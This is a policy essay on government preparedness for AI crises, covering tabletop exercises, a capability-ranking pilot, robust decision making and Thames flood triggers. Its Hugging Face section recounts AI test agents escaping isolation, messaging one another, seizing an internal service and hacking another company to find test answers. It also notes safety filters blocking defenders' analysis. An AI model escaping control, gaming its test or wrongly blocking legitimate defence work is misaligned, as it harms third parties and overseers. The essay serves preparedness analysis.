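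The exercises provide no evidence about how likely the crisis is, because RAND made it up. They also can't show whether a response would work, because the second turn is written before the session starts. Even excellent advice in the first turn would not stop the agents from spreading. The game also doesn't limit what players may ask for, so a long list of missing capabilities is almost inevitable. A pilot project has since tried to rank such capabilities.

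A sceptic could object that people who spend two hours fighting a rogue AI will ask for defences against rogue AIs. Phadnis and colleagues found some sign of such an effect in their transport workshops. Smith and colleagues say they chose to emphasise loss of control because they thought the potential harm was large enough to justify studying it, though they acknowledge that nobody knows how it would happen.

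Girven describes the goal of such exercises as "not prediction but preparedness". *AI Emergency Preparedness*, an earlier paper by Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) that called for regular drills, similarly requires only that a scenario be plausible. This justifies holding the exercise but does not make its wish list less biased. Smith and colleagues also repeat each scenario with people from different backgrounds, which reduces the effect of one group's quirks but does not correct a slanted script. Keeping the attacker's identity secret in the first turn helps more, because players have to consider several explanations and can reach different conclusions from the same facts.

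The best way to check whether a finding depends on the scenario is to change the scenario. Smith and colleagues plan to give some future groups rapid attribution or better-protected infrastructure and see whether it helps. They also intend to look for needs that recur in different scenarios. One candidate is the ability to analyse AI systems quickly and independently, which came up in Robot Insurgency, the European exercises and Two Moonshots, a RAND scenario in which China announces a $200 billion AGI programme and an American company says it has already succeeded. RAND designed all three, so they are not fully independent, but a need that appears in such different scenarios is probably not a product of any one of them.

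### The break-in at Hugging Face

A real incident in July 2026 allows a rough check of these findings. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, one of them unreleased, with some safeguards switched off and in a supposedly isolated environment. Without human direction, the AI agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call it the first publicly known case of AI models compromising an uninvolved company's systems from start to finish on their own. The dates below come from OpenAI's incident report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

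| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team notices agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; OpenAI's on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal software service; it makes repairs and resumes testing |
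| 8 July | Agents get onto the internet by another route |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, which has detected and contained the attack, announces it without knowing whose AI was responsible |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about stolen credentials, and the companies find the connection |
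| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the unreleased model and its relatives |

Hugging Face thus noticed the attack before OpenAI, whose agents were carrying it out, and the two companies contained it themselves. The agents had internet access for about twelve days before OpenAI stopped the tests. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), written before OpenAI's full report, concluded that OpenAI had learned of the break-in only from Hugging Face's announcement. According to OpenAI, its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, but nobody connected the alert with Hugging Face until the next day.

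RAND's players had been right about attribution. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events and could describe the attack in detail, but it could not identify who was behind it. It found out about a week after the break-in ended, when it and OpenAI discovered that they were looking at the same stolen credentials. That depended on OpenAI getting in touch, which a hostile government whose agents had done the same thing would be very unlikely to do.

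The alert of 27 June resembles, on a smaller scale, what the European officials experienced. OpenAI's staff found the unusual activity and traced it to the test, but they did not consider it serious enough to stop. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Its shutdown also shows why the players doubted that the government could manage a large-scale shutdown. OpenAI owned the models, but it did not find and shut down the last version until 29 July, nine days after it connected them with the break-in. A government would probably need much longer to do this across dozens of companies.

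The exercises missed some important things. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the work. The company then switched to a model it could run on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would normally take days. RAND's players had wanted to use AI for cyberdefence and to partner with AI companies, but Smith and colleagues mention no group that expected those companies' safeguards to hinder defenders.

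Robot Insurgency also began with an obvious disaster and a meeting of the president's advisers, whereas the real incident began with ambiguous alerts inside one company. The most important decision may have been the on-call staff's advice to let a test continue. One of Wasil and colleagues' 2024 scenarios was closer to the real incident. In it, a company's safety staff fear that an unreleased model will soon be able to hack its way out of the research environment. Wasil and colleagues recommended placing government auditors inside AI companies, as the United States places inspectors at nuclear plants. An exercise set in a company's operations room could test whether such an auditor would have stopped the run in June.

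In Fortune (2026), the policy researcher Helen Toner points out that no existing policy on advanced AI would have required the companies to alert the public or any part of government. Covino and colleagues add that the incident probably fell below the reporting thresholds in the AI laws of California, Illinois and New York. American officials would also have had few specialists to send. CNAS puts the annual budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main source of expertise on advanced AI, at about $10 million, compared with $88 million for its British counterpart.

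Two days after OpenAI's announcement, members of Congress from both parties introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) says the bill would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the ability to slow or stop them, and would give federal officials emergency authority to intervene. The players had found this authority missing. It would have been of little use in early July, however, because officials can't order a shutdown if they don't know something has gone wrong.

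A duty to report incidents would address the earlier problem. UVA Darden quotes a warning that badly designed rules could discourage companies from reporting voluntarily and leave the government knowing less. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by protecting companies that report promptly. But voluntary disclosure did not work especially well in this case. OpenAI made its announcement five days after the victim had gone public, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

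## A pilot that plans for government capabilities instead of likely threats

RAND's crisis exercises produced long lists of things players wished the government could do, but no way to choose among them. In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues published a small pilot of a method intended to help with that choice. They rated response capabilities against a varied set of AI crises and looked for those that help in many of the crises. The method draws on how defence ministries plan their forces and on robust decision making, a way of choosing a policy without first agreeing on a forecast.

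### Searching for the futures where a plan fails

Lempert and colleagues set out robust decision making in 2003. The analyst begins with a proposed plan and a computer model that can generate hundreds to millions of futures from different assumptions. The computer tests the plan in these futures and searches for the ones where the plan does badly. The analyst then revises the plan to cope with them and tests it again. Likelihood matters mostly at the end, when decision-makers must judge whether to pay for protection against the few bad futures that remain.

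Lempert and colleagues demonstrated their method on economic growth and the environment in the twenty-first century. Fixed near-term policies, from staying the course to a crash effort, all failed in some plausible futures. A policy that aimed at environmental milestones also did badly in some futures. The version that performed best set ten-year milestones and adjusted its measures every year to reach them, within a limit on cost. Compared with the alternatives, it did well in a wide range of futures under four different sets of values. The team then invented surprises and tested the policy against them. They present the work as a demonstration of the method and give no advice on the environment. RAND's own experts stood in for the public.

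### Regret and three ways to choose

Analysts often compare policies by their regret, which is how much worse a policy does in some future than the best available policy would have done there. If the results are costs, the regret of policy p in future f is

regret(p, f) = cost(p, f) − lowest cost of any policy in f

The invented example below compares three policies across three AI futures. Each cell gives the total cost of the policy and any damage in billions of dollars, with the regret in brackets.

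| Policy | Slow progress (70% likely) | Fast progress (20%) | Explosive progress (10%) | Expected cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 40 (20) | 200 (110) | 28 | 110 |
| Broad preparation | 20 (20) | 20 (0) | 180 (90) | 36 | 90 |
| Crash programme | 50 (50) | 50 (30) | 90 (0) | 54 | 50 |

A planner who minimises expected cost will wait, while one who minimises the largest regret (minimax regret) will choose the crash programme. A planner who satisfices sets a standard and picks the policy that meets it in the most futures. If the government can tolerate a cost of up to $30 billion, that policy is broad preparation, which stays within the limit in two futures, compared with one for waiting and none for the crash programme.

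Each rule has a weak point. The expected-cost choice switches straight from waiting to the crash programme once the chance of explosive progress exceeds about 27 per cent, if the other two futures keep their relative odds. Experts could easily disagree by enough to change the choice. Minimax regret needs no probabilities but depends heavily on which futures are in the table. Without the explosive one, the crash programme would have the largest regret of the three options. The satisficing choice depends on the standard, and at $100 billion only the crash programme meets it in every future.

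### Planning by capability and planning by threat

Military planners can list what their forces will probably have to do, such as moving a brigade overseas or finding a submarine, even when they don't know who their next enemy will be. Capabilities-based planning starts from such a list. Planners test each ability against many conflicts and give priority to the abilities that matter in most of them.

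A risk register starts from the threats instead, and Britain's preparations for pandemic influenza show how this can go wrong. The Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register* explains that the government assumed an influenza plan would largely work for other respiratory diseases, because they also spread quickly through close contact and have few easy countermeasures. But the government greatly underestimated how many people a coronavirus could kill. In a House of Lords debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2023), the opening speaker recalled hearing from officials that a coronavirus pandemic might kill up to 100 people, whereas about 211,000 had died by the time of the debate.

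A bad estimate was only part of the failure. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Chairs statement M1* (2024), the country's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, was outdated, and had never been properly tested. NHS Providers' *UK Covid-19 Public Inquiry Module 1 report* (2024) adds that planners concentrated on coping with the disease's effects rather than preventing its spread. A government that had listed contact tracing as a capability would have been better prepared for an unfamiliar virus, but only if someone had checked that it could trace contacts on a national scale. Planning by capability makes guessing the right threat less important, but it doesn't ensure that plans are tested or kept up to date.

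Mengesha and colleagues object that the National Security Risk Assessment, the classified document behind the public register, excludes emerging risks with an estimated likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year and has a two-year horizon. The objection to the horizon is partly out of date. Since 2023 the Cabinet Office has assessed accidents and natural hazards over five years and kept the two-year period for malicious acts. A criminal's use of AI would fall under the two-year period, and an accidental loss of control would presumably fall under the five-year one.

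Some forecasts put extreme AI risks well above the likelihood floor, so the floor is a less serious problem than the method's requirement for a probability at all, when experts disagree so widely about AI. The register also covers only sudden emergencies, while the government classes AI as a chronic risk, meaning a pressure that builds over years, so an AI crisis can enter only under another heading. The July 2026 edition added cyberattacks on water infrastructure and police systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, and a plan for those would help somewhat if the attacker were an AI agent.

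In their defence, officials do not expect the register to contain every risk. They look for consequences that many risks share, such as mass casualties or the loss of essential services, and build generic capabilities to deal with them. This is already close to capabilities-based planning, but generic preparation tends to suffer when planners concentrate on named threats. In evidence for the House of Lords report *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, Tim Watson, a cybersecurity professor, said that optimising for a list of bad things often damages general resilience.

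The government does test its generic capabilities. Its National Capabilities Assessment covered all 23 in 2026, and a red team challenged the work for the first time. Mengesha and colleagues want the assessment to include AI crises, for which it has no set of scenarios and no department clearly in charge.

### Building the matrix

The pilot pairs each scenario with each capability in a large table. The scenarios fall into four threat classes, and within each class they vary along three axes with two values each.

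| Threat class | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Concentrated or diffuse AI | Tangible or intangible harm | With or without recursive self-improvement |
| Power concentration | Intended or unintended | Legitimate or illegitimate use | Autonomous or human-approved action |
| AI and biology | Intended or unintended | Legitimate or illegitimate use | Concentrated or diffuse AI |
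| AI and cyberattacks | Intended or unintended | Concentrated or diffuse AI | Autonomous or human-approved action |

Three axes give 2³ = 8 combinations per class, or 32 scenarios across the four classes. The full matrix that Mengesha and colleagues describe has only 28. They do not explain which combinations are missing, and one of their charts has 29. The published scores fit a total of 28. Two of them, 0.04 and 0.32, are the rounded values of 1/28 and 9/28, and no whole number divided by 29 rounds to either.

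The team chose scenarios for variety and ignored their likelihood. If several fitted the same combination, it took the more severe.

A capability is a function applied to a target. For example, "contain" applied to "deployment" means cutting off an AI system that is already in use. The list has 65 such pairs. For each pair and scenario, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions and gives two scores.

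| Rating | What the rater judges | Values |
|---|---|---|
| A, applicable | Does the crisis create a need for this capability? | 0 or 1 |
| D, deployable | Could a competent government improvise it in time? | 0 or 1 |
| N, necessary | Would the response fail without it, because nothing can replace it? | 0 or 1 |
| E, effectiveness | How much would it change the outcome? | 1 (negligible) to 3 (major) |
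| X, externalities | How much harm would using it cause? | 1 (only money and effort) to 3 (severe) |

Each scenario also has a severity S, from 1 for a national crisis through 2 for a global catastrophe to 3 for a threat to human existence. A decision rule is a condition on these ratings, and a capability's score under the rule is the share of scenarios in which it meets the condition. For the no-regret rule,

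score(c) = |{s : A = 1, E ≥ 2, X ≤ 2}| / number of scenarios

where the upper part counts the scenarios s in which capability c passes. The other rules change only the condition.

| Rule | Condition | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | A = 1, E ≥ 2, X ≤ 2 | Helps, without severe side effects |
| Decisive only | E = 3, X ≤ 2 | Changes the course of the crisis |
| Do no harm | E ≥ 2, X = 1 | Helps, and costs only money and effort |
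| Load-bearing | N = 1, E ≥ 2 | Helps, and has no substitute |
| Worst case | N = 1, E ≥ 2, S = 3 | The same, in existential crises only |

Suppose an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud computers, and a rater is scoring a government power to make cloud companies shut them down. Other customers would lose service, so the rater might give A = 1, N = 1, E = 3 and X = 2. The power would pass the no-regret, decisive and load-bearing rules but fail the do-no-harm rule. It would pass the worst-case rule only if the scenario threatened human existence.

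All five are satisficing rules, like the $30 billion limit above, so the name "no-regret" overstates what the first one guarantees. It allows a moderate level of harm to bystanders, and a capability can rank first while being useless in several scenarios. The ratings also assume that the government acts in good faith, which may not hold in the power-concentration crises, where the government itself may be seizing power.

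### Coordination and containment

Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities. Members of the team did the rating, and no capability got more than two ratings. The team regards the numbers as illustrations of the method.

Mobilising institutions within the country and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule except the decisive-only one. On these ratings, both kinds of coordination help in almost every scenario but are rarely decisive. Under the decisive-only rule, containing deployed systems came first with 0.32 (nine of 28 scenarios), while institutional mobilisation scored 0.04 (one of 28).

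Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if the order is stable, a government could act before agreeing on how much risk to accept. But the agreement between rules is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rules overlap. Anything that passes the decisive-only or do-no-harm rule automatically passes the no-regret rule, and anything that passes the worst-case rule also passes the load-bearing one. "Mobilise institutions" is also so broad that it is bound to apply to most crises, whereas "contain deployed systems" is much narrower. A team that split mobilisation into five specific tasks might have found that none ranked first.

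The practical advice is worth following despite these doubts because it takes few resources. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to name a lead institution for each type of crisis in advance and to check which contacts they already have with AI companies, vendors and foreign regulators. They cite research from Chatham House, a British think tank, which found that governments built such networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19, rather than before them. Mengesha (2026) had earlier suggested, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, that this happens because many parties benefit from being able to respond together, but the burden falls on whoever builds that ability.

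A separate group gave similar advice. About 80 people from government, industry and research met in the United States Capitol in September 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports strong agreement among them on no-regret actions, which are worth taking no matter when advanced AI arrives. The federation's own list of options includes a coordination hub for the whole government, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center.

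In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 rated capabilities were both helpful and irreplaceable. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a single gap could make the whole response fail, so a government with only some of the capabilities "may effectively hold nothing". If each of the 12 had a 90 per cent chance of working, independently of the others, there would be only a 28 per cent chance that all of them worked. But the all-or-nothing result comes partly from the yes-or-no ratings, which can't describe a response that partly succeeds without one of the capabilities. Some losses of control also require fewer capabilities. For example, OpenAI and Hugging Face contained the break-in of July 2026 themselves.

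The team judged that a government could improvise only one of the 13 capabilities in time. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was widest for loss of control (62 per cent) and power concentration (57 per cent). It was smaller for biology (38 per cent) and cyberattacks (36 per cent), where existing agencies could do more of the work. These figures may be too high because, when rating each capability, raters had to assume that any capability needed to support it was missing, which makes improvisation look harder.

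The European Union has required reports of serious AI incidents since August 2026 and California since January, and AI companies have made if-then commitments about their own models. None of these requirements or commitments specifies what a government must be able to do after it receives a report.

### What the ranking leaves out

The pilot uses no probabilities, but its choice of scenarios affects the rankings much as probabilities would. Suppose one capability helps in all seven loss-of-control scenarios and nowhere else, and another helps in four biological and four cyber scenarios. They score 7/28 and 8/28, so the second ranks higher. If the team had divided loss of control into two classes of seven scenarios each, and the first capability helped in all 14, the scores would be 14/35 and 8/35. The first would then rank higher, without any new information about the world.

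American emergency planners ran into this problem in the 2000s. They derived a national list of target capabilities from 15 scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism, so the list was skewed towards terrorism too. Mengesha and colleagues accept that their own choice of scenarios also acts as a hidden weighting. They argue that declared axes at least let others see the bias, and that explicit weights would bring back the forecasts they wanted to avoid. A government could do better by publishing the ranking under several sets of weights. Capabilities that stayed near the top under all of them would have a strong case for priority, and the rest would be those whose priority depends on a forecast. The selection also favours fast progress. By the team's own rough coding, only 14 per cent of its scenarios would be possible in Slow Burn, the slowest of the government's five AI futures for 2030.

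More raters would help with the other obvious weakness. A full matrix has 65 × 28 = 1,820 cells, each with up to five ratings, so even one complete set of ratings could take about 9,000 judgements. The team tried using language models as additional raters but wants to check them against experts before relying on them.

Even a complete matrix would show which capabilities a government needs but not which it already has. It would rank capabilities without estimating their costs, so a minister couldn't use it to decide whether to buy the first on the list or the next five. It would also lack triggers for when to start building something expensive. The pilot doesn't yet include the step that gives robust decision making its strength, in which analysts put together a complete plan, look for the crises that defeat it, and revise it. The 13 capabilities rated so far don't provide much of a plan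 to test.

### The wider case for resilience

The pilot fits a broader argument that governments should put more effort into withstanding and recovering from AI's harms, whatever their cause. This argument appeals to people with different views on how fast AI will progress. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper by Frelinger and Mueller (2026), applies it to the rivalry between states. If a country expects that whichever country reaches AGI first will gain a permanent advantage, it may take great risks to win the race or to stop a rival from winning.

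The Rideout strategy is modelled on Cold War deterrence. Once both superpowers could survive a nuclear first strike and still retaliate, neither had as much to gain from attacking first. The strategy would make the American AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against rapidly improving AI-enabled weapons. It aims neither to win the AI race nor to slow it. One weakness of the comparison is that missile submarines remained a deterrent for decades, whereas a defence against AI-enabled weapons may need replacing every time the weapons improve.

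Jackson (2026) gives the economic version in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. He starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that complex, tightly connected systems will have accidents however good their safety devices are. As companies put AI agents into such systems, he expects "normal AI accidents" to become a permanent cost. AI's benefit then has to be measured after subtracting the damage from these accidents. Suppose country A gets advanced AI two years before country B, and each gains $100 billion a year from it. If accidents cost A $40 billion a year and B only $10 billion, B's total net benefit will equal A's six years after A starts.

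AI is spreading quickly through the infrastructure that would have to absorb such accidents. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI adoption in American critical infrastructure is growing faster than the ability to guard against the risks.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make resilience central for a different reason. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so relying on aligning models or keeping them out of the wrong hands will leave gaps. They also think AI will affect society only as fast as people and organisations change, which is slowly. If they are right, there should be time to strengthen hospitals, power grids and courts before the largest effects arrive. They call resilience the most neglected of the available defences.

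### If progress is too fast for resilience

All of these arguments are weaker if AI progress is very fast. In the example of the two countries, the yearly benefit was constant. If benefits and accident costs instead grow at the same rate from the day each country gets advanced AI, B's care never makes up for A's head start when that rate is above about 22 per cent a year. If they doubled every year, A's net gain would be $240 billion for every $90 billion of B's.

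Defences have the same timing problem. A programme might take 18 months to make a power grid able to withstand attackers ten times as capable as today's. If attackers' capabilities double every seven months, the defences will hold for only about five months after they are finished. If capabilities double every four months, attackers will be able to overcome the defences before the work is finished.

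Kapoor and colleagues would reply that an attacker needs access, equipment and time as well as capability to do damage. Defenders have AI too, and at Hugging Face it cut days of analysis to hours. If defence improves as fast as attack, the grid may be no worse off. Software defences could plausibly keep up. Measures that depend on construction, training or legislation seem less likely to, and resilience requires a lot of all three.

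The deeper disagreement is whether highly capable AI would have to wait for slow institutions at all. Kapoor and colleagues describe the opposing view, common among the heads of AI companies and some of their fiercest critics, that superintelligence would overcome such obstacles. They dispute it by citing their own tests, in which expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. These results are decent evidence that AI could not yet do open-ended research when they ran the tests, but poor evidence about 2029, since METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.

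Resilience also helps only if something is left to recover. Jackson deliberately limits his argument to futures between radical abundance and catastrophe, and most of the benefits he describes would disappear if people permanently lost control of AI. For that case, the pilot's most useful result may be a short list of containment capabilities. Its existential scenarios required only four capabilities that its global catastrophes did not: containment of compute, models, deployed systems and infrastructure. The team judged that governments could not improvise containment once a crisis had begun. A government that takes very fast progress seriously would have to build it early, accept that it might never need it, and also consider slowing AI development, which the Rideout strategy deliberately leaves out.

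## The Thames Estuary 2100 plan and decisions that wait for triggers

Mengesha and colleagues' ranking of capabilities doesn't include triggers, which are observable conditions, agreed in advance, that start a planned action. London's flood planners have used triggers since 2012 in the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which runs to the end of the century. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk from rivers and the sea in England, has monitored and revised the plan. Few other plans for deep uncertainty have been in use long enough to have a track record.

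### Uncertain seas and slow construction

About 1.42 million people live in the area the plan covers, behind 330 kilometres of walls and embankments. The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river in east London, closes when a storm in the North Sea pushes the tide too high. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of the plan's first decade, reports that central London is protected against a storm tide with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in any year.

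That protection weakens as the sea rises, and nobody knows how fast it will rise. At Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, the sea rose by an average of 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimetres a year from 1990. The highest official projection is a rise of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100. A Met Office and University of Bristol study, described in Xinhua's *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (2026), projects a rise of 1.2 to 1.8 metres around Britain by 2300, but more than 15 metres if ice sheets become unstable.

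Building flood defences takes decades. After a catastrophic flood in 1953, the authorities chose a site for the Thames Barrier in the late 1960s, began work in 1974 and opened it in 1984. A replacement could take up to 30 years and cost at least £20 billion, according to The Greenwich Wire (2026). If London waited until the defences were visibly failing, it would be unprotected for a generation, but building for the worst case now might waste money if sea levels rise less than that.

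The original planners also tested an extreme scenario, known as H++, in which the highest water levels rose 2.7 metres by 2100. They thought this very unlikely, but a flood in central London would do so much damage that they wanted to know whether any defence could prevent one. The test also let them check that the modest works of the first decades would not rule out the much larger works an extreme rise would require.

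### Adaptive pathways step by step

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out a general method for plans of this kind. The Thames plan, published a year earlier, illustrates the same steps well.

Planners start by listing the actions that could meet their objective. On the Thames these include raising the walls, upgrading the barrier, letting storm tides spill onto marshes, and building a new barrier further downstream. The most drastic is a barrage, a permanently closed dam with locks for ships.

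For each action, they then work out the conditions in which it would stop meeting the objective. Haasnoot and colleagues call this the action's adaptation tipping point, which is a level of change rather than a date. The barrier has two such limits. It can hold back storm tides only up to a certain height, and it can close no more than 50 times a year on average, because the Environment Agency cannot maintain the gates properly if they close more often. Higher walls upstream would postpone the second limit by letting more ordinary high tides pass through the open gates.

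The third step is to map the routes from one action to the next. Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019), in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*, describe a diagram like a metro map, with time or changing conditions along one axis. Each action is a line that ends at its tipping point, and planners must change to another line before then. The map also shows which early choices lead to a dead end. On the Thames, engineers could add a second set of gates and locks to a new barrier built with a single set, so building that barrier would not lead to a dead end.

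Planners then choose indicators that show how close each tipping point is, and set a trigger for each decision far enough ahead to allow for the lead time. If the indicator rises steadily,

trigger level = tipping point − rate of rise × lead time

Suppose a wall stops giving enough protection once the sea is 50 centimetres higher, and raising it takes 15 years. At 3.6 millimetres a year, the sea rises 5 centimetres in that time, so work can wait until the rise reaches 45 centimetres. The highest official projection implies an average of about 13 millimetres a year for the rest of the century, which means work must start once the rise reaches 31 centimetres. Setting the trigger therefore requires a forecast, but only of the rate over the next 15 years.

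### The plan's dates and its first full revision

Every five years, the Environment Agency checks ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the walls, barrier closures and the number of people at risk. It revises the whole plan every ten years. The first full revision appeared in 2023, and the table compares its deadlines with the original ones.

| Step | 2012 plan | 2023 revision |
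|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Choose the future of the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream | 2065 | 2050 |
| Have the chosen barrier option working; raise downstream defences again | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise upstream defences again | 2100 | 2090 |

The required heights did not change. Because the planners had tied each step to a water level, they could move the dates without redesigning the works. The upstream deadline moved by 15 years, partly because the Environment Agency adopted a higher projection and a higher estimate of present-day spring tides. Even if the sea rises exactly as expected, a deadline can move because planners find they misjudged the starting water level.

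The barrier decision moved for a different reason. The barrier option still has to be working by 2070, but according to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, planning and approval need more time before construction. In effect, the lead time grew from 20 years to 30. The planners also raised their estimate of the time needed to plan the downstream works, from 5 years to between 10 and 15.

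Seven options for the barrier remain open, and four of them have very similar balances of costs and benefits. Delay is useful because better projections could reveal clearer differences between those four. But until the Environment Agency chooses, it needs rights to land for every option, in an estuary where demand for land is very high, according to its *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*. For a new barrier alone, the agency is looking at areas of 4 and 7 square kilometres, and would need only one of them.

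Even a physical indicator such as the number of barrier closures can be noisy. By 2020 only three years had seen more than ten closures, but one of those, 2013–14, had 50. A trigger based on a single year's count would have been met that winter. The limit is an average, however, and the Environment Agency found no statistically significant increase in closures over the barrier's life. Many of that winter's closures were a response to river flow from heavy rain as well as to tides. But Hannah Cloke, a flood scientist quoted in PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?*, points out that nobody had planned for 50 closures and that it could easily happen again. She would prefer a decision on the barrier before 2040.

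She may be right. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that Environment Agency officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because its gates were closing more often than expected. According to The Greenwich Wire, closures could reach 50 a year by 2035, 15 years before the deadline for raising the upstream walls. The official replacement date is still 2070. But if a new barrier takes 30 years, the decision is due in 2030 if London needs it by 2060, and was due in 2020 if London needs it by 2050.

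The record so far is good evidence that a public body can keep monitoring for more than a decade and bring its deadlines forward when the evidence changes. It is much weaker evidence that triggers lead to action, because ministers have not yet faced the largest decision, which is to find £20 billion when an indicator crosses a threshold.

### How much warning a trigger gives

Suppose an alarm sounds when some quantity reaches a fraction f of the dangerous level. If the quantity doubles every d months, it will reach that level after t months, where

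f · 2^(t/d) = 1

Solving for t gives the warning time:

t = d · log₂(1/f)

At f = 0.1, the quantity has log₂(10), or 3.32, doublings left before it reaches the dangerous level, so the warning is about 13 months if it doubles every four months and 23 months if it doubles every seven. For a quantity that rises at a steady rate and takes 50 years to reach the dangerous level, the warning is 90 per cent of that time, or 45 years.

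Under exponential growth, setting the alarm lower adds little warning time. An alarm at a hundredth of the dangerous level, instead of a tenth, adds only another 13 or 23 months. If growth is accelerating, the warning is shorter still. For example, if the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes a fifth less time than the one before, the 13 months would shrink to between ten and eleven.

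By the same formula, work on a measure with lead time L has to begin when the level reaches 2^(−L/d) of the dangerous level.

| Lead time | Steady 50-year rise | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 98% | 30% | 12.5% |
| 3 years | 94% | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| 10 years | 80% | 1 in 145,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

If the water rose steadily, planners could wait until it was 40 per cent of the way to the dangerous level before starting even a barrier that takes 30 years. Nobody could sensibly set a trigger for a ten-year project under fast exponential growth, because the trigger would have to be a billionth of the dangerous level, and a great many harmless things would reach that.

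Much of what governments do falls in the lower rows. Planning alone for the downstream Thames defences takes 10 to 15 years. Laws are usually quicker, but still slow. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024, with many of its duties starting later. If a government began a law that took this long when an alarm sounded at a tenth of the dangerous level, the law would come into force about 16 months after the dangerous level was reached at a seven-month doubling time, and more than two years after at a four-month doubling time.

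Emergency laws can be much faster. In March 2020 the British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act within a week of its introduction, helped by a draft that officials had prepared for an influenza pandemic. A week is well under 13 months, so a trigger can work for AI if most of the slow work is finished before the trigger is reached. For a law, that work includes drafting, consultation and arguing over who gets which powers. Construction offers fewer such shortcuts, though a government can secure sites and permits in advance, as the Environment Agency is trying to do with land.

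Reviews also use up warning time. The Environment Agency published its monitoring results in February 2021 and the revised plan in April 2023. In those 26 months the sea rose by less than a centimetre. A quantity that doubled every seven months would have grown 13-fold, and one that doubled every four months 90-fold. Even with annual checks, an alarm could go unnoticed for almost a year, leaving little more than one of the 13 months of warning.

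### From the Thames to AI

Tying actions to levels instead of dates should work well for AI planning, because planners disagree so much about when AI will reach a given capability. Working out lead times first should also transfer well. A ministry could do both with little effort and without settling any argument about the intelligence explosion.

Finding a good indicator is harder. A tide gauge gives a reading in millimetres that hardly anyone disputes, and measuring the sea does not change its level. AI developers know which tests officials watch and can train for them or withhold results. The tests also become less reliable as AI improves. Suppose officials decided that serious danger begins when AI can manage tasks that take a person 1,000 hours. An alarm set at a tenth of that would sound at 100 hours, but METR's measurements are unreliable above 16. An alarm at 16 hours would give a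 useful warning of two years if task length doubled every four months, or three and a half years if it doubled every seven, but the best models of late 2026 are already past 16 hours.

The example also depends on knowing where the danger begins. Engineers can survey a wall on the Thames and calculate which tide would come over the top. Nobody can do this for AI, because the harm depends on who uses a system, what it can access and how well others have prepared, and experts disagree about all of these. An AI trigger therefore reflects a judgement about acceptable risk, and people who dislike the planned action will have good grounds to dispute the trigger when it is reached. Agreeing on the level in advance reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Several indicators would be safer than one, provided officials also agree beforehand what to do if the indicators conflict.

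Responsibility for the Thames defences is divided. The Environment Agency maintains only 12 per cent of the estuary's fixed defences, or 39 per cent by length, and other organisations and landowners maintain the rest. But the Agency sets the required heights, inspects the walls and runs the reviews for the whole estuary. In London, an 1879 Act also allows it to repair a neglected wall and charge the owner. Elsewhere in the estuary, it has no express power to make owners maintain their defences.

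No body has a comparable role for AI. A government could give a regulator the right to inspect models and order changes within its borders, which would come close to the 1879 powers, but the first company to cross the dangerous level may be in another country. Stopping when a trigger is reached also puts a developer behind its rivals, a disadvantage that landowners do not face when they raise a wall. Domestic preparations, such as protecting hospitals from cyberattacks, avoid these problems because a country can start them alone.

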